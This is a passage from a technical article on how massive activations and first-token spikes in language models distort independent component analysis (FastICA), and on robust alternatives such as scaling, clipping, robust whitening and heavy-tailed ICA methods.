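| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that squashes each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gates on attention | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Replacing the normalisation reduced the largest activation by 96%, while attention sinks became more common. Training only on later positions made the spikes ten times larger and the sinks far less common. In ordinary models the spikes help to form the sinks, but these results show that neither requires the other.

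### Artefact or function

Trained models can depend heavily on massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero at one layer of Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity became infinite and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Performance barely changed when they instead set the four activations to their average values, or when they zeroed four ordinary activations.

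Other models depend on them much less. Owen and colleagues repeated the test with BOS tokens and found that zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.0 to 26 million in Mistral 7B, but only from 4.9 to 5.3 in Falcon 2 11B and from 6.1 to 6.2 in Phi-4. They could not find a clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm.

Zeroing massive activations shows what a finished model relies on, but not whether it would have needed them under a different design, because training may have built other computations around a side effect. The retrained models are better evidence on that point, and they suggest that the extreme magnitudes are an artefact. In a small GPT-2, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head its own learned bias to use instead of a token, and the massive activations disappeared with no loss of performance. The same fix failed in the 1B model of Owen and colleagues,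 where the largest value was 1,512 with the bias and 1,416 without it. Combining two other changes reduced the largest value to 45 without lowering average benchmark accuracy.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, June 2026) argues against the idea that massive activations arise because one stream has to serve as both scratchpad and output. If that were the cause, a separate output channel should make them unnecessary. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two streams, an erasable one for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model reads its final answer. An outlier appeared in both streams, on the same dimension. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream made the outlier more persistent across layers and more concentrated on the first token.

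This evidence about massive activations is weaker than it first appears. In the 290M model, the dominant dimension of the protected stream was on average 7 times as large as the median dimension, and its value on the first token was 3.4 times its own average. The first-token value was therefore roughly 24 times the typical magnitude, far short of 1,000 times. In the standard comparison model, the dominant dimension was about equally large on the first token and elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension. All the models had similar perplexity, including one with an extra normalisation step that almost removed the large value on the first token. The test shows that a separate output channel does not prevent outliers, but it does not show that models need them.

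Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a role for massive activations that does not involve attention. A network of ReLU neurons divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. A very large entry can push an activation far from the boundaries between regions, so small changes to the input are less likely to switch a neuron on or off. In several kinds of network, massive activations appeared during training at about the same time as resistance to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to alter the prediction. Some of these networks were image classifiers with no attention, so attention sinks can't be the only reason massive activations arise.

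In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 59% to 2%, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57%. But zeroing the largest four also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so the lost robustness may partly reflect general damage. A more convincing test would be to train models without massive activations and check whether they are less robust.

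Current evidence suggests that many trained models need something in these positions, but that models with up to 7 billion parameters can learn to work without the extreme values. The exact values carry very little information about the text, since replacing them with their averages barely affects predictions.

### The spike as a source

In x = As, a spike is close to one extra source. Nearly all the length of its column of A is in a few coordinates, and its strength is zero on most tokens. The affected coordinates rise and fall together, so they do not count as separate sources. In Llama 2 7B, the largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141 across texts, or 5.5% of its mean, and the percentage is the same for the second largest. But spikes on delimiters can be much smaller than those on first tokens. If the pairing of the four values above is right, the source has roughly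 three levels: zero, a full spike, and a spike about 30% as large.

Unlike an ordinary feature's frequency, the first-token spike's frequency depends on the chunk length a researcher chooses. A million tokens contain about 244 first tokens if the chunks are 4,096 tokens long, and about 7,800 if they are 128 tokens long. Modeled as a binary source, the spike has an excess kurtosis of about 4,090 with the longer chunks and 123 with the shorter ones. For comparison, the "after" component that Liu and Han found in GPT-2 Small has an excess kurtosis of 298.

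Even when the spike along dimension 1415 of Llama 2 7B occurs at only one token in 4,096, it produces a standard deviation of about 40, whereas ordinary values typically vary by 0.3 to 0.6. Few ordinary features could be both this rare and this strong. A few tokens can therefore dominate the variance of a whole dataset. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers to the first principal component (PC1).

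The spike is also not independent of the other features. In Llama 2 7B, it occurs at the first full stop or newline, so its strength correlates with any feature for the end of a sentence. On first tokens, it occurs alongside features that are common at the start of a chunk, such as those for capital letters if each chunk begins with a new sentence.

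## How outliers distort whitening and the contrast function

The first-token spike can affect FastICA during both whitening and the search with the contrast function. Both effects are easy to calculate in an artificial example where the activations along one direction are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, except that a spike adds 100 on one token in a thousand, chosen at random.

### One spike, worked through

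A spike of height 100 that occurs in 0.1% of samples has a variance of 100² × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 10. Added to an ordinary signal with a variance of 1, it raises the total variance along the direction to about 11 and the standard deviation to 3.3. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, so the ordinary signal's standard deviation shrinks 3.3-fold to 0.30, and the spike's height falls to 30. In Llama 2 7B, the first-token spike gives its main coordinate a standard deviation of about 40, so whitening would shrink the ordinary signal there roughly 70- to 130-fold.

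For the excess kurtosis, we can use the fact that fourth cumulants of independent variables add and that the Gaussian part contributes nothing. With p = 0.001, the spike's fourth cumulant is

100⁴ × p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p)) ≈ 99,300

and dividing by the squared variance, 10.99² ≈ 120.8, gives an excess kurtosis of about 820. A clean feature that is on for 1% of tokens has 95. A search for the highest kurtosis therefore takes the spike first. Most random starts lead there too. Each FastICA update cubes a source's weight and multiplies it by the kurtosis, so the spike wins if its starting weight is more than √(95/820) ≈ 0.34 times the feature's. For a random starting direction in the plane of the two, that happens about 79% of the time.

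Log-cosh grows more slowly. For small scores log cosh y is close to y²/2, and for large ones it is close to |y| − 0.69. Its average over all tokens is

spike: 0.999 × 0.044 + 0.001 × 29.4 ≈ 0.07
feature: 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 9.3 ≈ 0.10

where the first term in each line comes from the ordinary tokens. A Gaussian score averages 0.375, and FastICA looks for scores far from that value. The distances are 0.30 for the spike and 0.28 for the feature. So log-cosh removes nearly all of the spike's lead, but the spike is still a very attractive component.

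The same calculation for other cases gives the following distances from a Gaussian.

| Source | Excess kurtosis | Log-cosh | Gaussian contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean feature, p = 0.01 | 95 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| The same feature among 4,096 in 512 dimensions | 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Spike of height 10 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Spike of height 100 | 820 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Spike of height 1,000 | 993 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

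The Gaussian contrast ranks the clean feature above the spike of height 100, but not above the spike of height 1,000. The contrasts change little above a height of 100 because whitening scales taller spikes down more. A source that is on for one token in a thousand can be at most about 32 standard deviations from its mean, whatever its height. But as the spike gets taller, whitening continues to shrink the ordinary signal along that direction, by a factor of 32 at height 1,000.

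Comparing the spike of height 100 with clean features understates its advantage. Its kurtosis is about 550 times that of a feature that overlaps with thousands of others, and its log-cosh contrast is about 23 times as large. In superposition, such a spike stands out under every standard contrast function.

### Slowly growing contrasts, and what whitening undoes

The contrast function determines how much each token influences a component. In the update, a token with whitened activation z and score y contributes z multiplied by g(y), where g is the derivative of the contrast. At a score of 30, g is 27,000 for kurtosis, 1 for log-cosh and practically zero for the Gaussian contrast. This is why Hyvärinen recommended functions that grow more slowly than the fourth power. He added that the Gaussian contrast is exceptionally robust only if the covariance matrix used for whitening is also robust,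 and that with an ordinary covariance matrix, log-cosh is already about as robust as FastICA can be.

His simulation tested how outliers affect both whitening and the contrast function. He mixed four signals, two with heavy tails and two with light ones, and added four outliers of ±10 at random places. He estimated the covariance matrix both with and without the outliers. The Gaussian contrast did slightly better than log-cosh, and both did clearly better than kurtosis. These differences were much larger when the covariance estimate excluded the outliers. In that case, the Gaussian contrast separated the signals almost perfectly, even though the outliers were still in the data. Excluding the outliers from the estimate required knowing where they were, so this was a test of the principle, not a usable method.

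In a two-dimensional example, the French feature lies along one axis and the dog feature along the other, each with unit variance and p = 0.01, and the spike of height 100 occurs along the diagonal between them. The variance along the diagonal is again about 11, so whitening compresses that direction 3.3-fold. This reduces the angle between the lines along which the two features lie from 90 degrees to 34. FastICA's components must be perpendicular after whitening, so they cannot match both features, whatever the contrast function. One component aligns with the spike and the other with the difference between French and dog.

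Computing the covariance matrix without the spike tokens keeps the features perpendicular. The Gaussian contrast then ignores those tokens and finds both features. Log-cosh still ranks the difference between French and dog above either feature, because each spike token adds about 70 to the total along either feature's direction and nothing along the difference, which is perpendicular to the spike.

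Slowly growing contrasts still suit sparse features for another reason. *On the Optimal Non-linearities for Gaussian Mixtures in FastICA*, by Virta and Nordhausen, derives the function g that estimates a component most accurately for several kinds of source. One source resembles a sparse feature, with a variance of 9 on a tenth of the samples and about 0.11 on the rest. The best g for it rises with the score up to about 1 and then falls quickly to zero, so the most accurate estimator gives large values almost no weight even in data without outliers. In the paper's simulations, this function beat the standard ones on that source, while log-cosh did best on a different heavy-tailed source.

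In a 2001 textbook written with Juha Karhunen, Hyvärinen and Oja give similar advice. They recommend log-cosh for general use and the Gaussian contrast when the sources have very heavy tails or robustness is very important. They consider kurtosis justified only for light-tailed sources in data without outliers. Neither condition holds for language models, because their features are not light-tailed and the residual stream contains outliers.

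### How much one token can move the answer

Statisticians measure this kind of vulnerability with an influence function. Suppose an estimator returns H(P) when the data have distribution P. Now replace a small fraction ε of the data with copies of a single point y, and write δ_y for the distribution that puts everything at y. The influence of y is

IF(y) = lim [H((1 − ε)P + ε δ_y) − H(P)] / ε as ε → 0

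An estimator is B-robust if its influence function is bounded, so that even an extremely distant point has a limited effect on the estimate. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) traces this definition to Hampel's 1974 work.

For a standard Gaussian, the influence of an outlier y on the variance is y² − 1, and its influence on the excess kurtosis is y⁴ − 6y² + 3. Both are unbounded. If one token in a million has y = 100, the second formula predicts a rise in excess kurtosis of about 100, close to the true 98. If one token in a thousand does, it predicts about 100,000, but the true rise is 820. The prediction is too high because the formula assumes the contamination is too rare to change the variance much. Influence functions are therefore unreliable for spikes that occur in every text, though they work well for a few stray tokens.

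Outliers matter for ICA because they can influence a component's direction. The textbook by Hyvärinen and Oja analyses this influence for a single component, assuming that the whitening is already robust. Even then, the influence function is never bounded for all z. A token far from the component's direction can have a small score y but a very long activation. Under the Gaussian contrast, a token with a score of 1 and a length of 1,000 contributes a vector of length about 610, because g(1) is 0.61. If y g(y) is bounded, as it is for the Gaussian contrast, only tokens nearly perpendicular to the component can have unbounded influence. For log-cosh and kurtosis, y g(y) is unbounded, growing in proportion to |y| for log-cosh and as y⁴ for kurtosis.

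*On the robustness of the deflation-based FastICA estimator* (Ollila, 2009) derives a closed formula for the version of FastICA that finds components one at a time, including its ordinary whitening. The formula shows that the estimator is vulnerable to outliers whichever nonlinearity it uses. Even a moderate outlier can make the separation worse than a plain guess if it lies in certain directions. A fuller analysis, *The Deflation-Based FastICA Estimator* (Ollila, 2010), adds that the order of extraction is crucial, because errors in the early components can dominate errors in the later ones. This is a concern when the first component is likely to be a spike.

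Citing this work, Virta and Nordhausen conclude that FastICA "will never be robust" because it whitens with the covariance matrix. Leyder, Raymaekers and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Component Analysis by Robust Distance Correlation*, describe this weakness using the breakdown value, the share of bad data an estimator can tolerate before its result becomes useless. The covariance matrix has a breakdown value of zero because one sufficiently extreme point can ruin it. *A cautionary note on robust covariance plug-in methods* (2014) calls simply substituting a more robust matrix naive and reports that doing so has caused problems with FastICA in practice.

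These worst-case results all show that some outliers can distort the estimate without limit, but not that massive activations can. An influence function treats an outlier as an error that pulls the estimate away from the true sources. But the model itself computes massive activations, in a fixed direction and at predictable tokens, so it may be reasonable for ICA to recover them as a component.

### Components that fit a single token

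FastICA's search can also produce spikes itself. In the extreme case, there are as many samples as dimensions, so the matrix of recordings is square. For any invertible matrix of source values, there is then a mixing matrix that reproduces the recordings exactly. The data therefore don't constrain the sources, and the algorithm can return whichever ones have the highest contrast. For heavy-tailed sources, these are signals that are zero everywhere except at one sample.

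Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, use "overlearning" to describe the spike-like components that ICA produces when there are too few samples or a lot of noise. They found such components both in artificial signals and in magnetic recordings of the brain.

The textbook demonstrates this with three heavy-tailed signals of 500 samples each, mixed into 500 recordings with a little noise. FastICA recovered all three signals when the data was reduced to the first 3 principal components, and recovered them with more noise when 50 were kept. With 400, it returned independent components that were flat apart from a single spike. A different ICA algorithm failed in the same way. A slower-growing contrast function helps little here, because with 500 samples in 400 dimensions, a direction that points at one typical sample has a log-cosh distance of about 0.24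 from a Gaussian, nearly as much as a clean feature.

Activation datasets have far more tokens than dimensions, but a component can still get high kurtosis by fitting a single token. With a million tokens of pure Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions, pointing a component at one token gave an excess kurtosis of about 0.26. This value grows with the square of the number of dimensions, reaching 0.6 in 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 Small, and about 17 in 4,096, as in Llama 2 7B. The last figure is more than ten times the value for the crowded feature in the table. Under log-cosh, the same direction in 4,096 dimensions has a distance of only 0.0012, less than a tenth of the crowded feature's. At these sample sizes, log-cosh gives little reward for fitting a single token, though it can still fit chance patterns spread over many tokens.

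Projection pursuit, the general search for unusual directions in data, carries the same danger. *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (2023) describes how a search can find fake signals in pure noise when the dimensions greatly outnumber the samples. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) gives an exact case for a search that minimises kurtosis. With an even number n of samples and at least n − 1 dimensions of Gaussian noise, one can always find a direction along which half the samples score +1 and the other half −1. The samples' excess kurtosis along that direction is −2, the lowest possible value, although the true value is zero.

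Too little data can also stop FastICA from finding real features. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) hid one non-Gaussian direction in Gaussian noise and proved that FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to recover it, while the best efficient algorithms need about d². In 512 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that is 69 billion samples compared with 262,144. On patches of photographs, FastICA needed only about d², which Ricci and colleagues attribute to the strong non-Gaussianity of real images. A massive activation is also strongly non-Gaussian and easy to find, but the weak features of a crowded layer are much closer to the case that requires d⁴ samples. With too little data, FastICA could therefore find the massive activation but few of the features.

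Särelä and Vigário describe a second kind of overlearning that more samples of the same signal do little to reduce. If a signal changes slowly, consecutive samples are nearly identical, and the artefacts become wide bumps instead of spikes. A signal of T samples that stays constant over blocks of k samples effectively has only T/k samples. Text also has slowly changing features, such as topic and genre. Liu and Han drew their million tokens from 10,000 documents, about 100 tokens from each, so a feature that is constant within a document has at most 10,000 independent samples, and a component could fit one unusual document.

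The simplest check for overlearning is to test a component on new data, because one that fits a single token or document should not respond to anything else. Liu and Han's "after" component scored about −22 on two newly written sentences containing the word, and between −1.0 and 1.5 on versions that replaced it with "when" or "through", so that component, at least, is not an accident of the sample.

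### Whether spikes break ICA

A spike that occurs often enough and independently of everything else satisfies the assumptions of ICA better than most features do. It is non-Gaussian and has a fixed direction, so few other sources are as easy to separate. In a 512-dimensional layer, it uses up one component and leaves 511 for the other features. The effect is usually smaller than in the two-dimensional example, where one component was half of the total. If feature directions are spread evenly over 512 dimensions, a feature has on average only 1/512 of its squared length along the spike, so whitening barely changes the angles between features. A feature that lies mostly along the spike's coordinates would still be hard to recover.

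An independent spike adds little noise to the other components. With a million tokens, chance overlap between the spike and a feature with p = 0.01 tilts the feature's component towards the spike by about 0.1% of its length under the kurtosis contrast. The tilt towards any other direction is about the same size, because whitening gives every direction unit variance.

The number of spikes in the sample matters more. Suppose a million activations in 512 dimensions include a single token with a value of 100 along one coordinate. The direction of that token's whole activation then has the highest excess kurtosis, 108, compared with 98 along the coordinate. The two directions are about 13 degrees apart because the activation also includes the token's other contents. With a thousand such tokens, the other contents largely average out, and the angle falls to about 1.4 degrees. A few rare outliers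 on different coordinates would therefore take up several components, each describing a particular token, whereas a frequent spike takes up only one, which describes the spike itself.

Dependence is harder to dismiss, because more data doesn't remove it. Leyder and colleagues warn that outliers can create new dependencies that violate the ICA model, and massive activations are tied to particular positions and punctuation. If an end-of-sentence feature is on for 1% of tokens, and the spike occurs on a tenth of those and nowhere else, FastICA would return one component for the spike and another for "end of sentence without a spike", as with the animal and dog features. The second component would miss a tenth of the tokens where the feature is on, but a researcher reading its top examples would probably still label it correctly.

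The damage is greater for a feature that rarely occurs without the spike. For example, a start-of-document feature and the spike might each occur on 0.1% of tokens and overlap on 90% of those. FastICA would then return one component for the pair and another for the difference between them. Neither isolates the feature, and the difference is near zero wherever the two overlap. A better contrast function doesn't help, because the feature and the spike rarely vary separately.

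Some of the harm comes from preparing the data. To prevent overlearning, the textbook suggests first reducing the data to its main principal components, and it describes a common rule of keeping just enough to explain, say, 90% of the variance. In middle layers, where the first principal component can explain up to 99.9% of the variance, following that rule could keep the spike and discard every other feature.

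The spike also makes the covariance matrix poorly conditioned, which is a problem when numerical precision is limited. In Llama 2 7B, the spike's coordinate has a variance of about 1,600, while ordinary coordinates have variances of 0.1 to 0.4. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors in the covariance matrix are around 0.0001. These errors are small relative to an ordinary coordinate's variance, but they can exceed the variance of the weakest directions, and whitening then scales those directions to unit variance along with their errors. Storing activations in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is riskier. The spike averages 2,557 in its largest coordinate, and bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 16 near that value, so the ordinary signal in that coordinate is lost on spike tokens before ICA begins.

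Experiments on real activations suggest that large values sometimes keep FastICA from converging. On a million raw activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, FastICA met the strict convergence rule in only 2 of 12 layers, compared with 8 after Liu and Han scaled each activation to unit length. On 100,000 activations per layer, it met the rule in 7 layers with or without scaling. Scaling changes every token's activation, including those without a spike, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to reducing the spikes. A run that fails the strict rule may still produce many good components.

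## Ways to make the analysis resist outliers

Liu and Han reduce the effect of outliers by dividing each activation vector by its length before running ICA. Statisticians have proposed several alternatives, most of which give extreme points less influence but keep the mixture linear. They designed these methods for data in which outliers are errors, but sparse features can look very much like errors.

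### Scaling activations to unit length

Liu and Han fit each layer of a model separately, as follows.

1. Divide each activation by its length, so that every token's vector has length 1.
2. Subtract the average activation and whiten.
3. Run symmetric FastICA with the log-cosh contrast, starting with as many components as dimensions.
4. Accept the layer if the last iteration changed every component by less than 0.0001.
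5. If the iterations run out first, accept the layer anyway if 95% of components meet that threshold, and flag the others as unstable.
6. If the layer fails this rule too, halve the number of components and start again, down to a minimum of 16.

Standard FastICA code measures the change as one minus the absolute cosine similarity between a component's old and new directions, so the threshold allows a turn of about 0.8 degrees. In GPT-2 Small, the fallback in step 5 can accept a layer in which 38 of the 768 components have not converged. Liu and Han still inspect these but avoid using them as primary evidence. The components they released for Gemma 2 2B use the same scaling, according to the model card, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*.

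The table below shows the results of testing the scaling and the fallback on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small with samples of different sizes. Each cell gives the number of accepted layers, then the total number of iterations across all 12.

| Tokens | Raw, strict rule | Scaled, strict rule | Raw, with fallback | Scaled, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 / 3,431 | 9 / 2,177 | 2 / 3,431 | 9 / 2,177 |
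| 3,000 | 3 / 3,294 | 5 / 3,155 | 3 / 3,294 | 5 / 3,155 |
| 10,000 | 2 / 3,499 | 6 / 3,206 | 4 / 3,383 | 6 / 3,206 |
| 100,000 | 7 / 3,224 | 7 / 3,055 | 9 / 3,010 | 9 / 2,710 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 / 3,492 | 8 / 3,107 | 6 / 2,954 | 10 / 2,741 |

With a million tokens, the two changes together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10, which Liu and Han report as a 400% increase. Part of the increase comes from the fallback's more lenient standard, which alone raises the count from 2 to 6 on the raw activations, with the same data and algorithm. Scaling alone raises it from 2 to 8.

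These numbers measure convergence, and an algorithm can converge to the wrong answer. Under the strict rule, the most layers (9) converged with the smallest sample, 1,000 tokens. With that many tokens in 768 dimensions, a component that points at one token has an excess kurtosis of about 590, even if the data are Gaussian noise. FastICA may have converged quickly on this sample because such directions are easy to find.

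Scaling changes every token, so the table also doesn't show whether massive activations stopped the raw fits from converging. The raw fits did much better with 100,000 tokens than with a million, although random samples of both sizes should contain about the same share of spikes. With 100,000 tokens, scaling only reduced the number of iterations.

Scaling should still help with spikes. In Llama 2 7B, a first-token activation has a length of about 3,000, nearly all of it along the spike's direction. After scaling, its length is 1, like every other token's. If ordinary activations spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions, their standard deviation along any direction is 1/64, so the spike is 64 standard deviations high instead of several thousand. If the spike occurs on one token in 4,096, it doubles the variance along its direction. Whitening then shrinks the ordinary signal there by a factor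 of 1.4, compared with 70 to 130 for raw activations.

Even after scaling, the spike has an excess kurtosis of about 1,000 and a log-cosh distance from a Gaussian of about 0.15, more than ten times that of the crowded feature in the previous section. So scaling repairs most of the damage to whitening, but FastICA will probably still assign a component to the spike.

### What scaling costs

ICA assumes x = As, and x divided by its length does not have this form. Suppose the directions for "French", "dog" and "citation" are perpendicular. On one token, French has strength 3, dog has strength 4 and citation is off. On another token, French and dog have the same strengths and citation has strength 12. The activations are

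x₁ = (3, 4, 0), with length 5
x₂ = (3, 4, 12), with length 13

and after scaling they become

(0.60, 0.80, 0) and (0.23, 0.31, 0.92).

French has the same strength on both tokens, but its score falls from 0.60 to 0.23 when the unrelated citation feature is on. The raw activations differ only along the citation direction, whereas the scaled ones differ by (−0.37, −0.49, 0.92), which is not the direction of any feature. Centring and whitening can't undo this because they apply the same transformation to both tokens. A researcher who has kept the raw activations could fit the components on scaled data and then compute scores from the raw data. The scores would be linear again, but any errors in the fitted directions would remain.

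The example exaggerates the effect, because one feature supplies most of the second token's length. In the earlier case of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, about 41 features are on at a time. If their directions are random and their strengths equal, length varies by only about 8% from token to token, so dividing each activation by its length is almost the same as dividing by a constant. But the distortion is severe on spike tokens. A first-token activation in Llama 2 7B is roughly 80 to 150 times as long as an ordinary one, so scaling nearly erases every other feature on that token.

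One argument for scaling is that the model's blocks take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input, so a token's raw length has little direct effect on what they compute. But features may add up in the raw stream while the model uses them in the scaled one, and it isn't obvious which version ICA should analyse. Liu and Han found that the scaled components were still useful for labelling and interventions (a later section covers those tests). Their project website lists the geometry of activations after normalisation under *Future projects*.

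### Dropping or clipping tokens

The simplest alternative is to delete the outliers. However, *Heavy-tailed Independent Component Analysis* (Anderson, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) points out that keeping only the data within a fixed distance of the origin generally leaves a sample that no longer comes from an ICA model. For example, suppose the features "French" and "dog" each have strength 1 along perpendicular directions. A token with both has length 1.41, so a cutoff at 1.2 deletes every such token. In the remaining data, the two features never occur together, so they are no longer independent.

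This matters less for massive activations. If the spike is independent of the other sources, deleting every token on which it occurs leaves the distribution of those sources unchanged. The spike tokens also have much larger activation norms than the rest, so a cutoff between the two groups would remove hardly any other tokens. The dependence in the French and dog example would also be slight if each feature were on for 1% of tokens.

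Deleting the spike tokens can even help FastICA isolate a feature that is statistically dependent on the spike. The previous section described a start-of-document feature that FastICA could not isolate because it coincided with the spike 90% of the time. Deletion leaves only the tenth of its examples that occur without the spike. The feature becomes rarer, but FastICA has a better chance of isolating it if the sample is large enough.

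Deleting by position is less reliable than deleting by length. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that leaving out the first position reduced the share of variance along PC1 from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%, presumably because massive activations also occur at other positions in that model.

Outliers have to be deleted before the ICA fit. In *Robust Independent Component Analysis*, Baloch, Krim and Genton (2005) mixed three signals of about 1,000 samples and added ten outliers. Ordinary kurtosis-based ICA failed to recover any of the signals. Replacing the extreme values in the estimated components afterward did not help, because the outliers had already changed the directions ICA found.

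Clipping, a compromise between deletion and scaling, caps each activation's length at, say, three times the median and leaves shorter activations unchanged. Ordinary tokens then still follow x = As exactly, and only the spike tokens are distorted as in the two-token example. Clipping seems preferable to scaling every activation if the spikes are the only problem, but it won't be enough if ordinary variation in length also slows convergence.

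### Robust scatter matrices

Another approach keeps every activation as it is and changes only the matrix used for whitening. A scatter matrix is any matrix that measures the spread of data and transforms as a covariance matrix does when the data undergo a linear transformation. Nordhausen, Oja and Ollila (2008), in *Robust Independent Component Analysis Based on Two Scatter Matrices*, compare several robust versions. One of them, Tyler's shape matrix, satisfies

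S = d · E[xxᵀ / r²], where r² = xᵀS⁻¹x

for centred data x in d dimensions. S appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to find it by iteration. Dividing by r² gives every token the same total influence however far out it lies. Huber's version leaves tokens within a chosen radius at full weight and reduces the weight only beyond it, which amounts to clipping.

Computing Tyler's matrix is similar to what Liu and Han do, since both divide each activation by a length. But Tyler's length accounts for the spread in each direction, so a token counts as long only if its activation is unusually large for that direction. More importantly, the division affects only the estimate of S. The researcher then applies the resulting whitening matrix to the original activations, so the mixture stays linear.

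Nordhausen and colleagues replace FastICA's search with a second scatter matrix. They whiten the data with the first matrix, compute the second on the whitened data, and take its eigenvectors as the components. This works because both matrices are diagonal in the coordinates of the independent sources. The covariance matrix always has this property, but most robust matrices have it only if the sources have symmetric distributions. Features that are zero or positive have asymmetric distributions. Replacing the data with differences between pairs of samples solves this problem, because the differences are symmetric by construction.

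In simulations with four sources, the two versions of FastICA did best on clean data. When about 1% of the samples were outliers, the methods with two robust matrices held up best. In another test, Nordhausen and colleagues mixed three photographs and blackened 60 of 16,900 pixels in one of the mixtures. The robust method recovered two photographs well, while FastICA recovered none well.

This method is difficult to use on language models for two reasons. First, a million tokens form about 500 billion pairs. Nordhausen and colleagues already considered 16,900 pixels too many, although they suggest using only a sample of the pairs. Second, the eigenvectors are unique only if no two eigenvalues are equal. Two features with the same distribution have the same eigenvalue, so the method cannot separate them. With hundreds of components, many eigenvalues would probably be close enough for sampling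 noise to mix the corresponding eigenvectors.

A researcher could avoid the second obstacle by whitening robustly and then searching for non-Gaussian directions as usual. Baloch and colleagues did something similar, as did Leyder and colleagues. Both groups whitened with the minimum covariance determinant, which looks for the subset of samples, often about 75% of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Leyder and colleagues consider robust whitening essential, and they also replaced the contrast function with a robust measure of dependence. When a tight cluster of outliers made up 10% of the data, their method was the only one they tested that kept its errors low. They tested it in at most six dimensions, and each evaluation of their dependence measure takes time proportional to the square of the sample size.

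Sparse features pose a more basic problem for this estimator. If a feature in a square mixture is exactly zero on 99% of tokens, the estimator can choose 75% of tokens that all have the feature off. The activations on those tokens have no variance along one direction, so the determinant is zero, and the estimator would select a subset that excludes the feature completely. Noise and overlapping features would prevent an exact zero in real activations, but the estimator would still tend to exclude the feature. The robust kurtosis that Baloch and colleagues use also tends to miss sparse features. It depends only on the values that divide the data into eighths, so it barely responds to a feature that is on for 1% of tokens.

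Leyder and colleagues warn that a robust method may miss structure that lies mainly in the tails. They recommend also running a classical method and investigating any disagreement. In language models, the structure that ICA looks for is mostly in the tails, so the two methods would probably disagree.

### Giving improbable tokens less weight

Many ICA algorithms amount to fitting a probability model by maximum likelihood. A point with very low probability under the model has a very large effect on the fit, because the logarithm of its probability is a large negative number. *Robust Blind Source Separation by Beta Divergence* (Minami and Eguchi, 2002) replaces the usual measure of misfit with one that gives likely outliers less weight. In their simulations, this greatly improved the separation when there were outliers and made no difference otherwise.

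Chen, Hung and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Independent Component Analysis via Minimum Divergence Estimation*, develop a related method and use it for whitening too. Their whitening gives each token the weight

exp(−γr²/2)

where r² is the token's squared distance from the centre, measured relative to the estimated covariance matrix, and γ is a tuning parameter. The search for components then weights each token by its probability under the assumed source distributions, raised to the power γ. At γ = 0, all tokens count equally and the method reduces to maximum likelihood.

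Whether this method helps depends on the distributions it assumes, and its whitening step assumes a Gaussian. After ordinary whitening, a clean feature that is on for 1% of tokens scores about 10 when it is on, adding about 99 to r². At γ = 0.1, those tokens start with less than 1% of the weight they would otherwise have, so the feature would have little effect on the whitening step.

The second step can assume a density with heavier tails. If the density is proportional to 1/cosh(πy/2), tokens where the feature is on keep about 22% of their weight, while tokens with a spike that occurs once in a thousand tokens keep 0.7%. But tokens with an ordinary feature that is on once in a thousand tokens get exactly the same weight as those with the spike, because the two have the same scores after ordinary whitening.

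The weights also multiply across components. With 768 clean features, each on for 1% of tokens, about eight are on per token, and each additional active feature divides the token's weight by about 4.5. The fit would then depend mostly on tokens with unusually few active features. A smaller γ would weaken both this effect and the protection against outliers. Chen and colleagues call the choice of γ critical and propose a way to select it from the data.

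### Sources without finite variance

The methods above treat outliers as contamination. Anderson and colleagues instead treat extreme values as part of the sources, which may have such heavy tails that their variance is infinite. Their 2015 algorithm requires a condition only slightly stronger than each source having a finite average absolute value. Its two steps correspond to whitening and the search for a rotation.

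The first step uses a shape called the centroid body. Along each direction u, it extends as far as the average of |u·x|, whereas covariance uses the average of (u·x)². Without the square, rare large values count for much less. If the first-token spike in Llama 2 7B occurs on one token in 4,096, it increases the standard deviation of its main coordinate 70- to 130-fold. After the algorithm makes the data symmetric by taking differences between samples, the spike increases the average absolute value only about three- to fivefold.

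The second step, Gaussian damping, keeps each sample with probability exp(−‖x‖²/R²). When the mixing directions are perpendicular, ‖x‖² is a sum of one term per source, so this probability is a product of one factor per source. Independent sources therefore stay independent after damping, whereas a sharp cutoff on ‖x‖ would make them dependent. An existing ICA algorithm can then find the sources because damping makes all their moments finite.

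The original algorithm was too slow for practical use. In *Heavy-Tailed Analogues of the Covariance Matrix for ICA*, Anderson, Goyal and colleagues (2017) give a faster version and choose R so that damping rejects about 25% of the samples. On artificial mixtures of recorded speech from six people, their method had fewer large errors than FastICA, which often failed to recover all the voices.

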